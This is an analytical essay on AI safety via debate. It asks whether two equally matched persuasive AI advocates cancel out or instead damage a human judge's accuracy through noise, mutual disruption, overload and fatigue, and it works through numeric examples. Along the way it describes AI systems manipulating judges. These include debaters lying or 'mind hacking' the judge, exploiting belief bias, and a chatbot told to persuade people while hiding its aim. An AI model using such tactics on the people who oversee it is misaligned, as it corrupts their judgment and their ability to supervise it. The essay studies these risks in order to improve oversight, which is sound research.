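# Why two opposing persuaders can damage a judge's reasoning instead of cancelling each other out

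## Two advocates, one judge, and the claim that their influence cancels

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. Researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It resembles a courtroom, where two lawyers argue before a jury that knows less law than either of them. In both settings, it is reassuring to think that if the two sides are equally persuasive, their influence will cancel and leave the judge or jury no worse off than if neither had spoken.

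Two very capable advocates may not cancel each other's influence. They might tire, confuse or upset the judge, or make the judge easier to sway, so that the judge reasons worse even though neither side wins more often. No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have had two advocates deliberately manipulate the same human judge, so the evidence for this is indirect and comes from studies of other things.

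Suppose a man with a torn knee ligament has to choose between surgery and physiotherapy. He wants to know which is more likely to get him running again, so he asks two equally skilled AI systems to argue one side each. For two hours they answer each other with trial results, recovery times, stories about patients like him and occasional reminders of how much he would regret getting this wrong. At the end he is still unsure. He is also tired, and when his wife asks him for the best argument for surgery, he can't give it, though he could have made a fair attempt that morning.

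Neither advocate won the judge over, but they may still have harmed him. If surveyed before and after the session, he would report a fifty-fifty leaning both times, so anyone who saw only the survey would conclude that the session had no effect on him.

An advocate is a person or AI system whose job is to win a judge over to one side. Cancellation is the claim that equal and opposite persuasion leaves the judge as if neither advocate had spoken. Damage is a drop in the judge's accuracy compared with judging without advocates. It compounds if two advocates together cause more damage than the more harmful one would alone. The man's trouble explaining surgery to his wife is a warning sign, but there is damage only if people in his position pick the better treatment less often after such a session than people who thought it over without one.

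### How debate and consultancy work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been instructed, for example, to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing. Each agent tries only to maximise its chance of winning.

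Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every destination, because each agent raises the point most likely to defeat the other's case, and the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the judge can check. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

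They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A fast algorithm H, which can only mark a statement true or false, takes the place of the human judge. Alone, H answers the questions it can compute directly, written H(q). If one agent may supply evidence x, the system can answer any question for which H would accept some x: ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent may then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first agent wins only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply. With enough further moves and perfect play, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding perfect play in board games of limited length.

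The judge, H, reads the transcript, but nothing in the transcript can change H. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory models judges as "limited but free of error". Such a judge cannot get tired or upset, so damage cannot arise in the theorem. The judge in their one experiment could not change either, because it was a neural network that the researchers had trained in advance and kept fixed. Two agents, one of them arguing for the true digit, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the network. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the agents.

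In the 2018 proposal, both agents may argue for the truth, so neither has to lie. Experimenters have since tended to assign each agent a side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend for three rounds, requires "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and forbids conceding. When one statement is right and the other wrong, one debater must therefore defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues also fixed the roles in their own experiment, reasoning that if an honest agent can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead agents to it.

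Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran the procedure with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. Each turn allowed 750 characters of argument, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story. After every round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at fifty-fifty scores −1 minus the length penalty, whether the debate left the judge thinking clearly or confused.

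Michael and colleagues compared debate with a version that has no opponent, called consultancy, to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, and a coin flip decides whether it is the right one. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, so the judge reads as much argument as in a debate. Because of the coin flip, a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of a common way of training AI, in which a model is rewarded according to how people rate its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

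The wish for an opponent comes from consultancy, in which a single advocate tries to persuade the judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Michael and colleagues' judges were more accurate with two advocates (84%) than with one (74%). Hopes that an opponent will help still drive research on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute says it wants to dramatically scale up work on debate for superhuman systems.

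### The cancellation claim at its strongest

In its crude form, the claim is that opposing influences add up to zero, so ten points of push towards surgery would cancel ten points towards physiotherapy. Two separate speeches could achieve this without any debate between the speakers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses such an arrangement, called double consultancy, as a comparison. The judge sees a case for each answer, and neither speaker rebuts the other.

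In a debate, each side can rebut the other, which makes it much more plausible that their influence cancels. Michael and colleagues write that neither debater should get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute, so an AI trained against such an opponent should stop making those claims. The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Irving and colleagues consider an agent that tries to "mind hack" the judge, meaning to talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, and if one debater needs several, the other can win by pointing out the manipulation.

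Some evidence suggests that exposure of this kind works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds on a policy issue and to hide that it was doing so. Disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive. One group saw a card that quoted the instructions, including the order to conceal the goal. But the card came from the researchers, who had no stake in the issue. The judge knows that a rival advocate has a reason to say "she is manipulating you" whether or not it is true.

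The advocates' influence also cancels only if they are evenly matched, since a much stronger agent can lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. This is easier to arrange with AI than with lawyers because the same model can argue both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest. They also propose checking whether the debate is settling down by asking for the judge's opinion as it goes on. If each new statement still swings the judge at the end, the debate has failed.

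The full claim is roughly that debate might help the judge and at worst does nothing, provided the two advocates have equal skill, knowledge and time, and each has a strong reason to expose the other's errors and tricks. Any influence that survives would then be either sound argument, which helps the judge, or unsound influence that the other side can match, which cancels out.

Irving and colleagues do not promise that floor. They hope that truth wins, but they warn that successful lies could be disastrous. They also expect the best-playing agents to try to influence the judge's belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. These tactics would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would hurt otherwise. So they accept that advocates act on the judge as well as on the verdict, which makes "which nets out" look like the weakest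 step in the argument. A push towards surgery can be offset by a push against it, but if one advocate tires the judge, it is not obvious that the other can offset that.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a forum post about AI in government, also gives rival AIs exposing each other's lies as one possible reason for optimism. It then offers five guesses about what might happen when two of them contradict each other in front of a politician who relies on both. But three of the five begin with the politician "paralyzed epistemically", and in one of those the politician goes on to trust one of the AIs disproportionately.

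### Reasons the judge can inspect

Rebuttal works on things a judge can inspect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both and call the honest kind "rational persuasion". The wider usage is safer because experiments on AI persuasion mostly count changes of mind regardless of how the speaker caused them.

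El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape what someone believes, prefers or does, if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to make the person's decision-making worse or less independent. Manipulative output need not contain a falsehood, because an AI can influence someone by playing on their fear without giving them any false belief.

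They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming a client about his body. The knee patient could meet both in one sentence if the advocate for surgery quotes a genuine re-injury rate just after the patient mentions wanting to run with his daughter. The physiotherapy advocate can correct or qualify the figure. It is less clear how it could undo the fear, and it may find it easier to frighten him too.

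In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and on their account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes to their detriment. If both of the patient's advocates manipulated him and he stayed at fifty-fifty, he suffered process harm twice even though his belief didn't change.

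Yet even this scheme could miss damage. In experiments with 10,101 participants in three countries, Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting the manipulative cues in the AI's messages, and used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Neither measure tests how well the person can now weigh evidence. The count is also a poor proxy for effect, since the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether the AI succeeded. A judge's reasoning could also be damaged without any manipulation, if honest reasons arrived faster than anyone could think about them.

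### How persuasive a single AI is

Speed matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered each experiment, filing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

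Ordinary members of the public moved opinion 4.7 points further than the control chat did. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points further after choosing the issues themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had already held a median of about 10,000 such conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

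The debaters typed 54 words a reply and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

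It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a stream of true and relevant facts also works as a mental shortcut, so it would be partly rational persuasion and partly manipulation.

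Listeners were bad at catching false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. This is probably the study's best argument for having an opponent, who could point out the false claims that listeners miss.

The shifts also faded, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Simon adds that outside the laboratory the hard part is getting anyone's attention. Both points are reassuring about election campaigns but less so about a judge, who has agreed to listen and may have to give a verdict the same afternoon.

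The study measures how persuasive a single AI is, and no participant heard a second AI argue the other side. Two copies of the same system would at least be equally strong, as cancellation requires. But if each talked as much as it did in these experiments, the judge would face about 74 checkable claims in one sitting, and Hackenburg and colleagues already worry that the claims from one AI could leave people "drowning in information".

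## When opposite pushes cancel and when they do not

Suppose a single number describes how the knee patient sees his options. It is positive when he favours surgery and negative when he favours physiotherapy, and it lies further from zero the surer he is. In the simplest model of a debate, the advocates just add to this number and subtract from it:

impression = evidence + push A − push B

Here "evidence" is the impression the patient would have formed on his own, which usually but not always points to the better treatment. Push A is what the surgery advocate adds by persuasion alone, and push B is what the physiotherapy advocate subtracts in the same way. He chooses surgery if the total is above zero. The model leaves out anything useful the advocates teach him, so it covers only the part of their influence that is unrelated to which treatment is better.

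If two persuaders each push a judge ten points in opposite directions, the pushes cancel and he chooses as he would have alone. Something similar can happen even when the judge reasons poorly. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a lawsuit in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and then shows the jury only some of it. The jury is biased from the start and wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. But in this model the jury has both faults from the start, and nothing the lawyers do makes them worse.

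### What cancellation assumes

The pushes cancel in the additive model only if all of the following are true:

- Both pushes act on the same scale, so that more of one makes up for more of the other.
- They are equally strong for this particular judge, and not just for judges on average.
- Neither push adds noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the right answer.
- It makes no difference who speaks first or last.
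- Hearing one advocate does not change how much the judge can take in, or how much weight the judge gives to the evidence and to the other advocate.

Fear is probably an exception to the single scale. If the surgery advocate makes the patient dread a second injury, the patient moves towards surgery. If the physiotherapy advocate then makes him dread the operation, he may move back to his original preference, but he now dreads both and may just want to stop thinking about his knee.

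Psychologists have long asked whether people combine conflicting reports on one scale. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, asked 50 students to estimate the value of used cars from two figures, the standard guide price and an estimate from a friend who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving the car. The friend was an ordinary competent driver, someone who had taken a few classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic. When the guide price was $350 and the friend's estimate was $700, the students' average answers rose with the friend's expertise, from $449 to $525 to $592.

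The additive model could not explain why the guide price mattered less when the friend was an expert. Based on the weights that Birnbaum and colleagues fitted to the answers, the guide price counted for about 64% of the judgment when paired with the ordinary driver's estimate and about 26% when paired with the mechanic's. If the students had been adding, the guide price would have had the same weight whoever the friend was.

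In another experiment, 50 students rated how much they would like a person whom one or two acquaintances had each described with an adjective. Birnbaum and colleagues had wondered whether people would treat adjectives like prices, since a person can be both loyal and malicious but a car can't be worth both $250 and $700. The ratings followed a similar pattern, in that an adjective moved the rating less when a second one accompanied it. This is some evidence that people put quite different information on one scale, and it counts against the idea that the weights stay fixed.

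Birnbaum and colleagues concluded that people take a weighted average. Applied to a debate, their model becomes:

impression = (w₀ × evidence + w₁ × push A − w₂ × push B) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Equal and opposite pushes with equal weights still cancel in the numerator, but the advocates' weights stay in the denominator, so the evidence counts for less. If all three weights are equal, the patient's impression is a third as strong as it would have been without the advocates. Its sign is the same, so if he must choose, he picks the same treatment. The weaker impression matters if he will only agree to an operation when he feels fairly sure, or if something trivial, like a remark in the car on the way home, can now change his mind.

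Judges in a debate might not average. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* reports four studies in which people averaged when they evaluated one package of information and added when they compared two side by side. In one study, law professors thought less of a job candidate whose CV listed some middling publications as well as an excellent one if they saw that CV alone, but the middling publications helped when they saw it beside another candidate's. A debate puts two cases side by side, so these results favour the additive model.

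Research on lone persuaders is harder to reconcile with averaging. *The Presenter's Paradox* (2012) reports seven studies on people who present a case and people who evaluate it. Mildly favourable points diluted the effect of strong ones on evaluators, but presenters did not expect this and included every point they had. By that logic, an AI that makes 37 checkable claims in one conversation should weaken its own case. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more.

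The weights may also depend on the circumstances. *A Varying-Parameter Averaging Model of On-Line Brand Evaluations*, by Johar, Jedidi and Jacoby, models how shoppers judge new brands. In the model, the weight of each new fact varies with time pressure and the shopper's knowledge, and the order of the facts can also matter. If time pressure changes the weights, a long speech from one advocate could change how much weight the judge gives the other's arguments.

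Equal strength is also hard to arrange. In the car experiment, a very low estimate for a car with a high guide price lowered the students' answers more than the model predicted, as if the students assumed that the friend had found a serious defect. An alarming claim may therefore outweigh an equally large reassuring one. Two copies of the same AI would have the same skill, but the one arguing the more alarming side might still influence the judge more.

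The advocates may also choose to push by different amounts. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, modelled a court choosing between two sides' explanations of the evidence when it can't tell perfectly which is more likely. A more extreme explanation is less likely to win but brings a larger payoff if it does. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its explanation, the court's decisions are biased towards the side whose explanation is less likely and more extreme. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at telling explanations apart or as the evidence grows. This result depends on bigger claims bringing bigger payoffs, as when a plaintiff sues for more money. A debater who gets the same reward for any win has less reason to exaggerate.

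### Four cases of damage

D(A) is the damage from advocate A alone, D(B) is the damage from B alone, and D(AB) is the damage when the judge hears both. Each must be averaged over questions where the surgery side is right and questions where it is wrong, because a lone advocate who always happened to be right would seem to help the judge.

- Full cancellation: D(AB) = 0.
- Partial cancellation: D(AB) is above 0 but no higher than the larger of D(A) and D(B).
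- Compounding: D(AB) is higher than the larger of D(A) and D(B).
- Superadditive damage: D(AB) is higher than D(A) + D(B).

If each advocate alone lowers the judge's accuracy by 10 points, joint damage of 6 points is partial cancellation, 14 is compounding, and 25 is superadditive. Superadditive damage is also compounding as long as neither advocate alone improves the judge's accuracy. The joint damage, D(AB), can also be negative, which means the debate improved the judge's accuracy.

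If the two advocates' pushes partly cancel, the patient would do best to hear neither, but hearing both would be better than hearing only one. If the damage compounds, he would be better off hearing one than both.

Pharmacologists make the same comparisons when they test two drugs together. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) describes one standard that compares the combination with the more effective drug alone, which is the comparison used for compounding. A stricter standard compares the combination with the sum of the drugs' separate effects. *Preventing Preterm Birth*, a review of drug combinations for stopping early labour, lists "super additivity" among the names for an effect larger than that sum.

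### Three worked examples

In all of these examples, surgery is better for half of the patients and physiotherapy for the other half. The evidence in a patient's mind has a mean of +1 when surgery is better and −1 when physiotherapy is better, with a standard deviation of 1. He picks surgery if his impression is above zero. Without advocates, he chooses the better treatment with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

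If each advocate's push is exactly 1 and adds no noise, the two pushes cancel fully. When the patient hears only the surgery advocate, his average impression is 2 if surgery is better and 0 if physiotherapy is better. He is right 97.7% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, for an average of 73.9%. When the physiotherapy advocate joins in, the average impressions return to +1 and −1, and his accuracy returns to 84.1%.

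**Noisy pushes.** Now suppose each push still has a mean of 1 but varies with a standard deviation of 1, independently of everything else. The same speech moves two patients by different amounts because one has a daughter he wants to run with and the other has an uncle whose operation went badly. Neither fact has anything to do with which treatment suits their knees.

Independent sources of noise add their variances. With one advocate, the variance of the impression is 1 + 1 = 2, and accuracy is the average of Φ(2/√2) and Φ(0), which is 71.1%. With both, the variance is 3 and accuracy is Φ(1/√3), or 71.8%. The second advocate removes the lean, so patients choose surgery exactly half the time, but barely improves accuracy. It is 12 points lower than with no advocate, compared with 13 points lower with one.

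*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but off target. Because it's predictable where the next shot will land, adjusting the sights can fix the team's aim. An equal and opposite advocate corrects a judge's lean in roughly the same way. Adjusting the sights doesn't help a team whose shots scatter, and a second source of scatter makes their shooting worse.

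If the patient knows that he is hearing only the surgery advocate, and that such advocates add 1 on average, he can subtract 1 before deciding. His accuracy with one advocate is then Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%, and the damage is 8 points instead of 13. With both advocates, the average biases already cancel, so he has nothing to correct and the damage is still 12 points. The damage now compounds, because two advocates do more harm than one. So whether noisy pushes compound depends partly on how well people allow for the bias of a lone advocate.

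Persuasion experiments rarely establish how much a push varies. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, report average shifts in opinion, which estimate the mean of a push, but the damage from two advocates in this example depends entirely on the spread.

**Advocates who disrupt each other.** Now suppose each advocate's presence doubles the noise in the other's push. Perhaps patients no longer know how to take a statistic once someone has told them not to trust it, so some dismiss it and others cling to it. Each push now has a standard deviation of 2, so the total variance is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and accuracy is Φ(1/3), or 63.1%.

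Together, the two opposing advocates cause 21 points of damage. The damage compounds, because it exceeds the 13 points from one advocate, but it is less than the 26 points their separate effects would add up to. With these numbers, a 6% increase in the noise of each push is enough to cause compounding. For the damage to be superadditive, meaning above 26 points, each advocate would need to make the other's push about 3.4 times as noisy.

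Finally, suppose the patient can follow one long speech well enough to discount all the persuasion in it, so a lone advocate does no damage. With two speeches, he loses track in 30% of cases and guesses. His accuracy falls from 84.1% to 0.7 × 84.1% + 0.3 × 50%, or 73.9%. All of this damage, about 10 points, is superadditive because neither advocate would have caused any alone.

*Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models how people might end up guessing. A decision-maker with limited attention faces several experts, each of whom wants her to take a different action. As approaching her gets easier, more experts do it, and the later ones have less appealing proposals. Eventually sorting good proposals from bad ones isn't worth the effort, so she picks at random which to think about and ends up worse off than when she had fewer to choose from. Each expert gains by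 approaching her and ignores the harm to everyone else.

Persson's model supports the general idea more than the example. The overload comes from a growing number of experts with separate proposals, so two advocates on one question may not be enough to cause it. Persson also shows that a single expert can overload the decision-maker deliberately. If the law forces him to disclose something awkward, he can hide it among irrelevant facts. An advocate who did this would cause damage even without a rival, so adding one might make less difference.

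| Example | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with both | Damage from one | Damage from both | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pushes, no noise | 73.9% | 84.1% | 10 points | 0 | Full cancellation |
| Noisy pushes | 71.1% | 71.8% | 13 points | 12 points | Partial cancellation |
| Advocates who disrupt each other | 71.1% | 63.1% | 13 points | 21 points | Compounding |
| Too much to follow | 84.1% | 73.9% | 0 | 10 points | Superadditive damage |

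In all four rows, patients who hear both advocates choose surgery half the time, so a record of which side won would look the same in each.

### Why "superadditive" is a fragile label

Of the three examples in the table that show any damage, the superadditive one shows the least, so "superadditive" does not mean "most damaging". Tang and colleagues warn about the same confusion in pharmacology. Two drugs can be highly synergistic and still too weak to treat anyone, and a powerful combination may get all its power from one drug.

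The label also depends on what a researcher would expect from two advocates who don't affect each other. The researcher could add their separate damages or use what pharmacologists call Bliss independence, in which each drug acts only on whatever the other leaves untouched. If the drugs alone produce shares y₁ and y₂ of the maximum effect, the expected joint effect is y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂.

We can apply this to a judge by treating his whole advantage over a coin toss, 34 points here, as the maximum damage. One noisy advocate destroys 38% of that advantage. Two who acted independently in Bliss's sense would destroy 62%, leaving accuracy at 63.0%. The advocates who doubled each other's noise left it at 63.1%, so by this standard they don't interact, even though the example consists entirely of an interaction.

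Tang and colleagues point out that the same pair of drugs can be synergistic by one standard and antagonistic by another. They also describe a tendency to favour whichever standard makes synergy easier to find. Anyone looking for superadditive damage in a debate should probably choose the standard before seeing the data.

Whether two influences appear to interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, give the example of a memory test in which a longer delay lowers recall by 16 percentage points for people who studied a lot and by 30 points for people who studied little. These figures could arise even if the effects of study and delay on memory strength simply add together, because the chance of recalling a word does not rise in a straight line with strength. The figures therefore don't establish that extra study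 protects against forgetting. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* applies similar reasoning to how people judge whether statements are true, and notes that a change of scale can remove some interactions.

The same thing can happen to the patient. Suppose each advocate weakens the evidence in the patient's mind by half a unit, so that its mean falls from 1 to 0.5 with one advocate and to 0 with both. His accuracy falls from 84.1% to 69.1% and then to 50%. One advocate lowers accuracy by 15 points and both together lower it by 34, more than twice as much. The damage to accuracy is superadditive even though the advocates' effects on the evidence are additive.

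Compounding is a more robust finding because it requires only that accuracy be lower with both advocates than with either one alone. That ordering stays the same under any rescaling of accuracy that keeps higher scores above lower ones, but it may change if we measure a different quantity. In the noisy-push example, a measure of discrimination, which ignores lean, would show compounding even for the patient who does not adjust for a lone advocate's bias.

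### Models that yield harm because someone built harm into them

A sceptic could fairly object that these examples prove nothing, since anyone can get harm out of a non-additive model by choosing the right interaction. If each advocate halves the noise in the other's push instead of doubling it, as a good rebuttal might, accuracy with both is 79.3%, well above the 71.1% with one. The arithmetic doesn't make doubling more likely than halving.

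Economic theory also leaves open whether competition between persuaders helps or harms the judge. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists some models in which competition leads persuaders to disclose more and others in which it leads them to disclose less. Persson describes a model by Kartik and colleagues in which extra experts can leave the decision-maker worse off because each expert has less incentive to acquire information, a reason unrelated to overload. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), by contrast, limited attention can help the listener, because rival persuaders may disclose more when paying attention takes effort.

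Some of these models rule damage out by assumption. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), a receiver who gets nothing useful from two opposed senders can always fall back on the choice it would have made without them, so it never ends up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Similarly, a perfectly rational patient who noticed that he had learned nothing from two hours of listening could go with the opinion he had that morning. The advocates can damage him only if they have some effect that he can't undo by deciding to ignore them. The patient who could no longer give his wife the best argument for surgery may have lost the morning's opinion altogether.

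Experimental evidence also suggests that opposition protects people. In *Complementary and competitive framing of driverless cars*, 1,006 people read a blog post that used either complementary frames, which supported each other, or competitive frames, which pulled in opposite directions. They then read a second post that challenged the stance of the first. Complementary frames polarised opinion, while competitive ones neutralised the effects of framing and made opinions harder to shift. This is direct evidence against the idea that hearing both sides makes people easier to sway. But the researchers measured attitudes, which have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgment got better or worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* bears on judgment more directly, and, as its title indicates, people's judgments improved through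 debate.

The examples with interactions show only that compounding and superadditive damage are possible. The noisy-push example is less vulnerable to the sceptic's objection because its advocates don't interact. It relaxes just one assumption of the additive model, and that assumption was implausible because people surely differ in how a given speech affects them, and some of those differences must have nothing to do with the truth. Unless rebuttal removes that noise or the debate supplies enough useful information to make up for it, two perfectly matched advocates will leave judges less accurate than they were before the debate.

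### The argument as a whole

The case for expecting damage from two capable advocates has three premises:

1. Two opposing advocates can set off processes in a judge that lower accuracy, and lower it more than either advocate would alone, without favouring one side.
2. Advocates who are trying to win would set off these processes, either on purpose or as a side effect.
3. The useful information in the debate does not make up for the loss.

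If all three are true, judges who hear both advocates will be less accurate than judges who hear neither, even if each side wins equally often. If the advocates' effects don't compound but only partly cancel, the judge is still worse off than with no advocates, but there is no reason to attribute the harm to the combination.

The first premise is a claim about people, so a model cannot establish it. It needs evidence that real judges tire, get confused or become upset when two advocates oppose each other, and that they judge less accurately as a result. Evidence that one long speech tires people would not be enough, because the premise is that the two advocates together do more harm than either alone.

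The second is not obvious, because a tactic that hurts the judge without favouring either side doesn't win debates. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* describes a case with two possible equilibria. Each sender gets the same payoff in both, but the receiver does better than its default in only one. Advocates in that position have no reason either to harm the judge or to avoid harming it. Harm would then depend on whether the tactics that win debates also damage judges.

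The third premise requires a lot of the debate in some of the worked examples and little in others. With noisy pushes, the patient would return to 84.1% accuracy if the debate made the evidence in his mind about 1.7 times as strong. If the advocates double each other's noise, the evidence would have to become three times as strong. If the patient guesses in 30% of cases, he would have to be right in 98.8% of the rest.

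Whether a debate can do that depends on what the judge already knew. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had not read the story being debated, so almost every true statement they heard was new to them. A patient who has spent a week reading about knee surgery can learn less from two hours of argument about it, but the argument can damage their reasoning just as much.

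## Exhaustion and overload

Two advocates can overload a judge who could have coped with either one alone. Suppose the knee patient has an hour, and needs half a minute to read each claim and another minute to check it. The surgery advocate makes 37 checkable claims, about as many as the unrestricted AI made per conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The patient can read and check them all in 56 minutes. If the physiotherapy advocate then makes 37 more, reading all 74 takes 37 minutes, and in the 23 minutes left the patient can check only 23 claims, down from 37 with one advocate.

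He cannot ignore the surplus, because he has to read a claim to know whether it is worth checking. The 51 claims he never checks may still influence him.

Rebuttals make the overload worse. Suppose the surgery advocate tells the patient that most people in a trial were running again within a year. The physiotherapy advocate answers that the trial recruited only young athletes. The surgery advocate says a second trial found the same in older people, and the physiotherapy advocate replies that a surgical implant company paid for it. To decide how much to trust the first claim, the patient has to assess four claims, three of which are about other claims, and remember how they fit together. If each side opens with 10 claims, every claim gets a reply and every reply gets a counter-reply, he ends up with 60 claims, compared with 10 if he had heard only one advocate's opening speech.

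An overloaded judge still has to choose, so he falls back on something quicker than checking the arguments, such as which advocate said more, sounded surer or spoke last. If one advocate talks far more than the other, this shortcut biases his choice. If the advocates are two copies of the same AI, equally long-winded and confident, the shortcut depends on trivial differences and his choice is close to random.

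How much this lowers accuracy depends on the shortcut. In the earlier example, where the patient lost track in 30% of cases and guessed, his accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.9%. If he had instead used a shortcut that is right 70% of the time, it would have fallen only to 79.9%. *Not Too Much and Not Too Little*, an article on consumer choice, cites several studies in which simple rules did very well, especially when people had a lot of information.

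The single line of argument in Irving and colleagues' design is meant to keep claims from piling up like this. A good opponent also shows the judge which claims to check, and 23 well-chosen checks may help more than 37 random ones. But this works only if the opponent is selective. An advocate who disputes all 37 of the other side's claims doesn't help the patient decide which to check first.

### Overload and fatigue

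Overload means too much arrives for the time available. Fatigue is a decline over time, even when the work gets no harder. Ten minutes of dense argument can overload a fresh judge, and a judge who was never overloaded can still tire after three hours of slow, easy argument. Extra time per claim should relieve overload, and rest should relieve fatigue.

Neither problem requires the advocates to disagree. A lone surgery advocate who made 74 claims would also leave the patient with 51 he had no time to check. In each round of Michael and colleagues' study, judges had as much to read in consultancy as in debate. Under those conditions, fatigue compounds only if an argument between two people is more tiring per page than a speech by one. It may well be, since the judge has to keep track of who has answered what, but evidence that long sessions are tiring wouldn't establish it. Outside experiments,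 a second advocate usually makes the session longer.

### How much information is too much

Most research on information overload concerns managers, accountants and shoppers. Rötzel (2024), in *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload*, describes the usual finding as an upside-down U. As people get more relevant information, their decisions improve up to a point and then get worse. He cites experiments in which performance fell rapidly beyond that point, and one in which people working from summaries made better decisions than those working from the detailed data.

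If the U is right, a second advocate could help or harm depending on how much the judge has already taken in by the time the first one finishes. A patient who knew nothing and has heard five claims probably needs to hear more, but one who has just worked through 37 may not.

It isn't clear how well the number of claims predicts overload, though. *Dealing with information overload*, a review, separates the quantity of information from qualities such as complexity and relevance. It reports that overload increased with the amount of information in some studies and decreased in others, perhaps because people differ in how much they can manage.

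*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a task closer to judging a debate, in which 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of AI answers to the same question. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when a single model had written them all, which made them closer in quality. At the slower rate, comparing all 15 pairs among six answers to one question would take 2.6 hours.

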